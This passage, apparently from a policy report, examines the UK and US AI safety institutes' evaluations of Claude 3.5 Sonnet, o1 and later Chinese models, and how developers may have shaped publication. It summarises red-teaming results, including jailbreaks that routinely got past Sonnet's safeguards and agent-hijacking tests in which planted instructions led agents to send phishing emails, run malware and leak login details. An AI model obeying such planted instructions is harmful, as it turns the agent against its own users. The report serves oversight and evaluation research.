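In biology, o1 did worse than human experts on four of US AISI's five question sets and about as well on the fifth, which tested reading tables. This time the testers also tried to improve the model's performance by asking it each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and taking its most frequent answer. On that measure, it matched the experts. They then rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that models had been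 getting some multiple-choice questions right by ruling out the wrong options. US AISI concluded that it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real risks.

In AI development, o1 scored 48% and the best reference model scored 49%. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 scored 50% and Sonnet 67%. A good part of that gap comes from one group of tasks, in which the model must use tools that may be broken. Sonnet succeeded on 72% of attempts at these tasks, o1-preview on 73%, and o1 on 24%. If o1 had matched Sonnet on them, its software engineering average would have been about 57%. The tool-calling faults may well explain o1's low score, since it would be odd for a newer model to do so much worse than its own preview version for any other reason, but the report does not say so.

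NIST's summary describes o1 as largely "on par with the reference models", apart from its additional abilities in cryptography. The results support that for the version the institutes tested, but they don't show that the o1 on sale was no more capable than its rivals. The faults could have hidden some of o1's ability, so the scores are best read as a minimum. UK AISI wrote that it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of what o1 could do.

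The o1 report supports no conclusion about the model's safeguards. OpenAI's system card describes the company's own jailbreak tests, but the institutes published no findings that readers could check them against. Anyone comparing the two reports, published a month apart, would therefore find detailed evidence that Anthropic's safeguards had failed but no evidence either way about OpenAI's.

### What the disclaimers rule out

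Both reports open with about a page of warnings. The most important is that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI had said similar things since its founding, but here the warning applied to named commercial products. It meant that Anthropic and OpenAI could not advertise that two governments had found their models safe, and that critics could not use the safeguard results to claim that the governments had found Sonnet unfit for release.

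The institutes said they were cautious because they had tested only a few areas, for a short time, with methods that were still changing. They also said that the models were pre-release versions, so later changes could alter the results, and that users would have much longer to find better ways of working with a model or getting past its safeguards. Nearly all of these limits mean the tests may have understated a model's abilities or the weakness of its safeguards, so a low capability score in either report is weaker evidence than a high one.

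In both reports, the institutes also warn that they cannot provide a "reliable comparison" between models. Almost every main finding compares the tested model with a reference model, but the institutes explain that they were asking a narrower question, whether a new model was significantly more capable of something harmful than those already available. For the Sonnet report, they had designed their agents to work especially well with the two Sonnet models, which gave the upgraded Sonnet an advantage over OpenAI's models. If it still did not do much better on dangerous tasks, the institutes could be more confident that it was not a large advance. The same design would be unfair to a customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes also did not account for price, though a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money.

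The two reports support this warning. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in both as a reference model, under the same version number. On the American AI development tests, it averaged 46% in November and 30% in December. The model had not changed, but US AISI had raised the number of attempts at each task from five to ten, altered the limits on time and messages, and changed how the agent submitted its work. The December results also omit one of the nine tasks, but excluding it from the November average would lower that average only to 44%.

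The upgraded Sonnet fell from 57% to 49% on the same tests, while its score on the British apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%. The December tests of Sonnet used the version on sale, so a small change in the model may have contributed. If a model's score can move by 16 points in a month without any change to the model, a difference of one or two points between o1 and Sonnet is too small to show which is better. Sonnet's score from the first report is also not comparable with o1's from the second, so the table above allows comparisons down a column or within a cell, but not between columns.

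The error margins in the reports mainly reflect how the results might differ with another selection of tasks, so they do not fully capture this problem. The o1 report adds that the margins do not cover changes in the agent's design.

### How far models have moved since

The models scored in 2024 are now two years old, and their scores are no guide to what current models can do. The best Cybench result in either report was o1's 45%. Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks and reported in April 2026 that the model had solved every one on every attempt. Anthropic considered the test no longer informative about the most capable models.

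The British cyber scores became outdated just as quickly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a model first completed an expert-level task, one that could require ten years of experience, in 2025. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a later set of tasks, including six that were estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process.

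In biology, both 2024 models did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It published that finding as a general trend, without the model-by-model results that it and US AISI had given for Sonnet and o1.

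## How much did developers shape the wording and timing of the 2024 findings?

Anthropic and OpenAI each saw the institutes' initial findings before releasing the model, and the public saw the results weeks later. Each company therefore had a chance to object to the wording or ask for more time. No drafts, emails or lists of requested changes appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether either company did.

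This silence is not evidence for or against interference by the companies. Some points are documented, such as when a company received findings, and readers can infer others from patterns in what the institutes published. The rest is unknown, including whether either company asked for any changes to the wording.

### What the American agreements provide

On 29 August 2024, less than two months before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave US AISI access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements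 to both companies.

The announcement contains nothing about publishing results, and the memoranda do not appear to be public. It is therefore unknown whether the companies had any formal right to read drafts of the 2024 reports, strike out trade secrets or block publication.

Both the institutes and the developers presented the tests partly as a service to the developer. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who said that the work "strengthens our ability to identify and mitigate risks". UK AISI's testers wrote that they needed enough time to "report back to frontier AI labs in advance of model deployment". The need to fix weaknesses before launch is enough to explain why the companies saw findings early, and early sharing does not imply that they had a right to approve the text.

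It is also unclear how much the companies saw. Both technical reports refer to "initial findings", while NIST's web summary of the o1 tests refers to "the findings". The institutes do not mention sending anyone a draft report when they describe this step. A company that receives only scores can dispute them, but it has less opportunity to argue about the report's wording than a company that receives a draft.

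CAISI has since renegotiated both memoranda and signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, MeriTalk reported. The later agreements do not appear to be public either, so the terms on prior review, confidentiality and consent to publish are unknown for all five companies. The White House has also not published its August 2026 framework for early access. Within a week, a non-profit group asked two government offices for the full text and the names of the participating companies, in letters collected in Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026).

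### What the British agreements provide

The British arrangement began in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. According to TIME, officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details.

The government then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The companies considered this unacceptable. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They came to believe that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning such arguments, because the tests depended on access.

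In return, the government got the companies' agreement not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Some researchers had worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. Developers therefore had a documented role in shaping the terms of access and accepted limits on what they could learn about the tests, but this does not establish who could approve a published result.

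The UK government published memoranda with the three companies only in 2025, after both joint reports had come out. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to continue research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for three years and gives the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models.

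These memoranda mostly cover other matters, such as public services, infrastructure and scientific research. None of the three has terms on keeping test results confidential, prior review or consent to publish, and none is legally binding.

These gaps are weak evidence about 2024. All three memoranda came too late to govern the joint reports, and all are "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, meaning they leave such agreements unaffected. The phrase is common in legal documents and doesn't prove that binding agreements exist. But a company is unlikely to give outsiders an unreleased model without some promise of confidentiality, and UK AISI treats information from pre-release access as commercially sensitive, so some confidentiality terms probably exist. It is unknown whether they cover the institute's conclusions as well as the company's secrets.

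In March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan referred an MP to GOV.UK for the "full details" of the memoranda with the three companies, according to Parallel Parliament. UK AISI has at least one other agreement. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a separate research memorandum, under which the two organisations will produce "joint publications". A company that co-writes a paper has a say in its wording, so readers of UK AISI's later work need to check whether a developer co-wrote it. The covers of the two 2024 reports name only the institutes.

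| Agreement | Date | Full text public? | Terms on reviewing or publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK access promise from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | June 2023 | Apparently not | Unknown |
| US memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, renegotiated later | Apparently not | None in the official announcement |
| UK memorandum with Anthropic | February 2025 | Yes | None |
| UK memorandum with OpenAI | July 2025 | Yes | None |
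| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Yes | None |
| UK AISI research memorandum with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Apparently not | "Joint publications" of research |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown |

### Writing the report before the model arrives

UK AISI's practice is to approve a draft report before it receives a model. This should have limited a developer's influence over at least part of the text. The institute compares the practice to preregistration, in which scientists record a study's plan before collecting the data.

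The draft sets out the methods, the expected headline statements, the scores to use for comparison, the marking rules, and guidelines for adapting prompts and jailbreaks once the model is available. But staff choose the final prompts and settings later. Research directors and outside advisers comment on the draft before testing starts.

Suppose a draft commits the institute to reporting the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. If the figure turns out to be 85%, the developer cannot easily persuade the institute that it measured the wrong thing, because staff chose the measure before anyone knew the result. The procedure protects the wording less, since the developer could still argue about whether 85% makes a model "vulnerable" or "highly vulnerable" and about what the summary should mention first.

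UK AISI designed the procedure mainly to save time and catch mistakes during short test periods. The drafts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished reports, as they often can when a scientist files a study plan in a public registry. The institute described the procedure as its general practice but didn't mention the Sonnet or o1 tests. It is a fair inference that UK AISI followed it for its half of the joint reports. Whether US AISI did the same is unknown.

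### "Highly vulnerable" and "remains vulnerable"

In May 2024, UK AISI wrote that all the models it had tested remained "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Six months later, the Sonnet report used the milder phrase "remains vulnerable" about a named model. The institutes twice added that their results were "consistent with prior research" on other AI systems.

The November report's wording is milder than the May post's only in places. The institutes also wrote that testers had "routinely circumvented" Sonnet's safeguards, a phrase that TIME quoted, and UK AISI doubted that the safeguards would stop determined users. The report gives precise compliance rates for a named product, while the May post showed its attack results in a chart of colour-coded models. The November report was probably more damaging to Anthropic, even without the word "highly".

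The results do not obviously justify dropping that word. Under attack, the upgraded Sonnet answered somewhat fewer requests within five attempts than the models tested in May, but this time UK AISI had not adapted its attacks to the model. Testers might have reached similar rates with the same effort as in May.

One possible explanation for the change is that Anthropic pressed for it. The company had a motive, because it was the only developer whose safeguards the institutes tested in the report, and an opportunity, because it knew the initial findings at least four weeks before publication. A sentence noting similar results for other companies would have been an obvious request.

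But the institutes had good reason to write that sentence without being asked. It was true, and UK AISI's May results were part of the evidence for it. The joint report gave safeguard results only for the two versions of Sonnet, so without the sentence a reader might have concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were unusually weak. The May post did not need such a sentence because its results covered several models. The need for scientific context therefore explains the addition well, but it does not explain why "highly" disappeared.

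NIST's conventions for naming commercial products explain less. At the front of both reports, US AISI and UK AISI state that identifying a product does not imply that either government recommends it or considers it the best available. NIST uses similar language in many publications that mention commercial equipment. This version also covers the British department, which suggests that American house style influenced the joint text. But the disclaimer is meant to stop companies from presenting a mention as praise. It does not directly address how strongly an institute should describe a weakness, though a general habit of caution about named products may have affected the tone.

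The circumstances of the May results, rather than the November ones, may be part of the explanation. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, announced the May results as the institute's "Product 1" in a progress report, now on the AI Security Institute's website, under a heading that included the words "now we ship". The institute was new and was presenting its first results on the eve of an international summit, so it had reason to choose a memorable phrase. Because the models were anonymous, no company could complain that the phrase singled it out.

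UK AISI may also have softened its language without being asked. Its chief scientist said openly that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with developers, and officials had learned in 2023 how much they depended on the companies' goodwill. Staff might therefore have removed a strong adjective before Anthropic saw the text. The published version would look the same whether or not Anthropic had requested the change.

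The record shows that one phrase became milder while the evidence became more specific. The institutes most likely added "consistent with prior research" for scientific reasons, whether or not Anthropic also welcomed it. The reason "highly" is missing is unknown, and may simply be that a different author chose the words.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 June | Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which UK AISI had already tested |
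| 29 August | US AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Before 22 October | The institutes shared initial findings on the upgraded Sonnet with Anthropic |
| 22 October | Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet |
| 19 November | The institutes published the Sonnet report, 28 days after the release |
| Before 5 December | The institutes shared initial findings on o1 with OpenAI |
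| 5 December | OpenAI released o1 |
| 18 December | The institutes published the o1 report, 13 days after the release |

One passage in the Sonnet report gives 10 October as the model's release date, which would make the delay 40 days. This is almost certainly an error, because the introduction and the model's technical name both give 22 October.

The companies were the first to tell the public about both sets of tests. A short paragraph in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint government testing and an independent assessment by METR, a private research organisation that evaluates advanced models. It gives no results, and neither does OpenAI's system card for o1. Customers could therefore read on launch day that two governments had tested the model, but had to wait two or four weeks, depending on the model, for the findings. Neither company claimed in these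 passages that the institutes had approved its model. But mentioning government testing without the results may reassure people even when the tests found serious weaknesses, as they did in Sonnet's safeguards.

Developers continued to publish some of the information themselves. In September 2025, NIST (2025) directed readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for descriptions of the security improvements the companies had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI.

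A delay of 28 days was still an improvement on UK AISI's earlier practice. UK AISI had tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with US AISI. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch post, according to FedScoop, but UK AISI did not publish a report on the test at the time. UK AISI also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, but the test became public only when three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

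UK AISI seems to have kept most of its results private at this stage, whether they were good or bad for the developer. If the two people described the Gemini Ultra result correctly, publishing it would probably have pleased Google, so sparing developers embarrassment was probably not the only reason for secrecy. The institute cited security and intellectual property. Protecting intellectual property serves companies' interests, so developers could have influenced what the public saw without objecting to any particular report.

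### Why the reports came out after the models

The institutes had a reason not to publish before launch, since a report would have revealed an unreleased product. That reason no longer applied on launch day. They could have published alongside the company that day, or within a day or two, but they waited longer and did not explain why.

The institutes may have needed time to finish the reports. The Sonnet report was long and the first of its kind, and officials in two countries probably had to approve it. But in both reports, the institutes wrote that staff had prepared "a report on their findings" while they had access to the model, before the public could use it. Either these were early versions that needed much more work, or they were nearly complete and something else delayed publication.

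The o1 timetable suggests that testing was not the main cause. The o1 tests went less smoothly, yet the report came out in less than half the time. By December, the institutes had a format to follow and could reuse many of the first report's explanations and disclaimers, in places almost word for word. The second report was also shorter and had no safeguard results. Writing and approval therefore probably took up a good part of the 28 days.

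The institutes may also have been giving Anthropic time to fix the weaknesses, as security researchers often do when they warn a company privately and wait before publishing. UK AISI wanted developers to improve their safeguards in response to its feedback, which fits this explanation. But the institutes never said that they had agreed on such a delay with Anthropic, or that Anthropic had fixed anything between October and November. The explanation also cannot account for the 13 days between o1's release and the report on it, because that report contains no safeguard findings.

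The government's calendar may have mattered more. The Sonnet report came out on 19 November, the day before an international network of AI safety institutes opened its first meeting in San Francisco. Ilott and Leung had written about the upcoming meeting the week before. In May, UK AISI had published its anonymised results the day before the Seoul summit. This pattern suggests that officials chose the dates for effect. No similar event explains the 18 December publication, although the approaching holidays and the change of American president in January were both reasons to finish soon.

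Anthropic and OpenAI may also have asked for the delay. A company would prefer its launch coverage to be about what the new model can do, and a government finding that jailbreaks usually work would spoil that, so Anthropic had a clear motive. OpenAI had much less reason to worry, because the o1 report mostly found the model to be about as capable as others already on sale. The delay was longer for Sonnet, as one would expect if fear of bad publicity was the cause, but the institutes' inexperience with the first report and the date of the San Francisco meeting could also explain the difference.

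The delays and the earlier sharing of findings are documented. It is reasonable to infer that preparation and the international meeting affected the publication date of the Sonnet findings. It is unknown whether either developer asked for more time or had a right to it.

### The missing o1 safeguard results

The o1 report has no safeguard section, so readers might suspect that OpenAI kept its safeguards out of the report after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

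A more ordinary explanation for the missing o1 jailbreak results is that the version the institutes tested did not yet have all its planned mitigations. The results could have made the finished product look worse than it was, and OpenAI could fairly have objected. The institutes also tested a pre-release version of Sonnet, but did not say it was missing any protections. Staff were also short of time because they had to run the other tests twice.

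The report's wording also suggests that there was no finished safeguard section to remove. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that their joint evaluation "assessed three domains". On biology, UK AISI said that it had findings it was not publishing. If it had also withheld safeguard results, one might expect it to have said so, though nothing obliged it to.

The incomplete mitigations are therefore the most likely reason, but this is an inference, because the institutes never said so. It is also not known who decided to leave safeguards out of the tests. OpenAI might have refused to allow safeguard testing, or the institutes might have decided the results would be worthless.

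From 5 December, the institutes could have tested the version of o1 that customers used, so missing mitigations cannot explain why the gap lasted. In the Sonnet report, they had promised more extensive tests after release, "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", but the equivalent passage in the o1 report contains no such promise. The change might reflect a decision about o1, general uncertainty about US AISI's future after the November election, or routine editing of a shared text.

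### The withheld British biology results

UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models, while US AISI published its own. A developer's objection is an unlikely cause, because Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to object, and only to the British results. The American tests used a public set of questions about ordinary laboratory research, so the results revealed little that could help someone plan an attack. UK AISI's work can draw on much more sensitive material. Its testers have written that studying how AI might contribute to serious harm often requires secret information about "specific paths to harm and about threat actors". The institute's general policy is to withhold such material.

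UK AISI's publication of biology results in May weakens the security explanation, because it shows that the institute did not consider every biology score too dangerous to release. But those scores belonged to anonymous models, and a high score next to a product's name could show a would-be attacker which model to use. The later tests may also have been closer to real weapons work than the May questions, in which case even a general conclusion might have revealed something useful.

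National security is the best-supported reason for UK AISI withholding the 2024 results. It would also explain why the institute published broad biology trends in December 2025 without model-by-model results. UK AISI seems to have been willing to release biology results or to name a model, but reluctant to do both at once. The national security explanation is still an inference, because the only qualification UK AISI gave was "at this time".

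In an answer in Parliament in January 2026, Narayan said that the institute aimed to publish results where "commercial and security sensitivities" allowed, according to Parallel Parliament. His answer makes it harder to rule out commercial reasons for withholding results altogether. When ministers combine the two reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular result is secret because it could help an attacker or because it could embarrass a company.

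## Which models have institutes named since 2024, and are foreign ones treated differently?

After their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the two institutes published mostly on their own, UK AISI mainly about American models and CAISI mainly about Chinese ones. UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, contains no later joint UK–US report on an American model. In July 2026 the institutes again published a joint assessment of a single commercial model, this time a Chinese one.

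The table gives the main publications. A "critical" headline is one that announces a weakness or a failure.

| Date | Institute | Model | Developer's country | Named? | Tested before or after release? | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Yes | After | Critical |
| 26 November 2025 | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | US | Yes | Opus 4.5 before; others not given in summary | Neutral |
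| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Yes | After | Neutral |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | More than 30 models (trends report) | Not given | No | Not given by model | Neutral |
| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | US | Yes | Not stated | Neutral |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | US | Yes | Not given in summary | Neutral |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Yes | After | Neutral |
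| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | China | Yes | After | Neutral |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Yes | After | Neutral |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | China | Yes | After launch, before the weights were public | Neutral |
| 28 September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | US | Yes | Not given in summary | Critical |
| 23 October 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | US | Yes, but not in the title | Not given in summary | Critical |

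### From anonymous charts to named models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the anonymised entry, names no commercial models in its charts of capabilities, safeguards and persuasion. Most of the capability charts show each model as an unlabelled point above its release date. Where UK AISI had to distinguish between models or companies, it used labels such as "Model A", "Provider 1" and "Provider F". It also labelled two open-source models A and B, although it didn't need a developer's permission to test them.

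A reader with a list of release dates could probably guess which models some of the points in the capability charts represent. The safeguard charts give far fewer clues, and they contain the results a customer would most want. One shows the 40-fold rise in the expert time needed for a jailbreak, from ten minutes for Model A to more than seven hours for Model B. Another shows that two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold in the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. UK AISI has said it does not intend to compare developers, but these charts compare them without naming them.

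By April 2026, UK AISI was comparing models by name. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared that month, after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. UK AISI named Claude Opus 4.6 as the next best model, with an average of 16 steps.

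The post also notes that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system, and that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. UK AISI's summary of its GPT-5.5 evaluation, published a few weeks later, is similar in tone. It calls GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models the institute had tested on cyber tasks and the second to finish one of its attack simulations.

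UK AISI did not explain in the Mythos Preview post why it was now willing to name and rank models. The size of the jump in cyber capability is a plausible reason. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models substantially exceeded that trend. It may also have named them because the post ends with security advice for British organisations, and a warning is more useful to them if it identifies the product.

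These findings were also easy to publish about a partner. A report that a model is unusually good at hacking alarms the public, but customers also learn from it that the model is very capable. The Mythos Preview post contains no results on safeguards, which would be less welcome to a developer.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek shook the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, a strong open-weight model that it said was cheap to train. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported CAISI's test results on 30 September. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

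The most striking results concern security. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The result is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the underlying rates. If the American agents almost never obeyed an attacker, the DeepSeek agent might still be fairly reliable.

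Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%, perhaps because its figures cover other models or sets of requests.

Part of the difference may come from how CAISI ran the tests. According to TechRepublic, CAISI tested model weights on local machines rather than through the developers' services. That can only be true of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI must have reached those two through a company's service, where extra filters may have blocked some requests. The fairest comparison would be between R1-0528 and gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that anyone can download, but the announcement gives no separate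 figure for gpt-oss. CAISI's approach is still realistic for a business that runs DeepSeek on its own servers, because the business would not have DeepSeek's filters either.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and by more than 20% in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but CAISI's figure implies that it cost about 54% more. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

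In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond these results, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested one Chinese company's models, which is too narrow a basis for a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The announcement also omits warnings given in the full report. According to MeriTalk, CAISI stated that including a model did not imply endorsement, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model", and that its measurements had known methodological limitations.

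In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open models himself, accused NIST of turning open science into a "security scare". He pointed out that NIST's report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair correction to anyone who read "risks" as an accusation of sabotage, but it does not address the hijacking and jailbreak results, which show that an outsider could misuse the models regardless of DeepSeek's intentions.

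### Four more Chinese models

CAISI's later headlines were neutral, and its findings were more mixed. In December 2025, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still lagged behind the leading American ones. The report's wording is a little less favorable than its scores. CAISI described the model as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, but on one of the two cyber benchmarks Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%. On one of the two mathematics benchmarks it scored 93.1%, the highest in the comparison, which included GPT-5.

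CAISI also measured how far the model followed the Chinese government's line. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English.

CAISI (2026) next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks, since V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that no developer could have trained on. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing where the model did badly.

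The cost result had reversed since the previous September. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An office that only wanted to promote American products would have had reason to leave this out.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more credit, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It calls the model's security "mixed". None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even under a public jailbreak. However, it never refused to develop working exploits for software weaknesses when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other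 Chinese ones.

The assessment names the American models it used for comparison and gives their scores. On the exploit development benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The American companies' additional protections were off for these capability tests and on for the safeguard tests. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results, which protected the Chinese developer from an unfairly low score.

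The assessment's cover is dated 8 July 2026, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it must have been finished or revised at least nine days later. Both this assessment and the Kimi K3 assessment came out after press reports in early June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model. In the attack called "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On the exploit benchmark it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved full control of the target, which the strongest models did in about half of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

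The institutes called the work preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests. They disclosed that they based its overall cyber rating on a single benchmark. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark differed from the 21.4% CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, which shows how unstable such figures can be. The institutes name Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 throughout but refer to their rivals only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

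### How the treatment differs from 2024

The closest match to the DeepSeek result is the 2024 result for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also answered most harmful requests under attack. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so nobody can tell from the rates which model was safer. The Sonnet report was titled "Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet", while the DeepSeek report's title included the phrase "Shortcomings and Risks".

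| | Joint reports on US models, 2024 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Chinese models, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Neutral | Critical | Neutral |
| Ranking | Compared models but warned that the comparison was not reliable | Chinese models "lag behind" American ones | Months behind the US frontier, or position among Chinese or open-weight models |
| Disclaimers | About a page at the front | In the full report, not in the announcement | Mostly about method |
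| Developer's own claims | Not part of the main findings | Not part of the key findings | Checked for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |
| Contact with developer | Initial findings shared before release | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Some of the difference in wording follows from the evidence. In 2024 the institutes could truthfully write that Sonnet's weaknesses were consistent with earlier research on other systems. By September 2025, American models responded to only 8% of malicious requests under the jailbreak that CAISI used, compared with 94% for DeepSeek, and omitting that gap would have misled readers.

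A second difference in treatment, from the same month, is harder to explain by the evidence. In mid-September 2025, UK AISI described its work on weaknesses in American products under the title "How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security", and NIST also stressed the companies' improvements. Two weeks later, weaknesses in DeepSeek's models were presented as a reason not to use foreign AI. There was a real difference to report, because the American companies had cooperated and fixed problems, while DeepSeek had no such arrangement. But the headlines gave the impression that American companies were improving their security and Chinese models were dangerous, even though testers had found flaws in both.

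The American body has also published hijacking tests on a named American model. In a technical article, NIST describes experiments on agents that used the upgraded Sonnet, which it introduces as one of the best models at resisting such attacks. NIST presents the work as research into ways of measuring hijacking.

### Is it a double standard?

The record supports the charge when it comes to which models CAISI chose to evaluate and how the administration presented the DeepSeek results. There is much less evidence that CAISI measured Chinese models unfairly.

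All five publications in the first table that carry CAISI's name are about Chinese models, with American models as the baseline. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations must have produced results on American products that it could have published once those products were on sale.

Access explains part of this. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on rented servers, so it needed no agreement with Z.ai, and the company had no chance to object. But American companies release open weights too. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the model's scores in school mathematics, reading comprehension and 14 languages, and explains that the aim was to compare methods, not to produce "safety-oriented results". CAISI could also have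 made gpt-oss the subject of a report instead of using it only as a comparator. The institutes did not always need open weights, since they tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released its weights.

The lack of any partnership with Chinese developers fits the pattern better. CAISI could lose its early access if it published a hostile report on an American partner, but it has no comparable relationship with DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot. If this is the reason, it explains why an institute would apply a double standard, but it does not rebut the charge.

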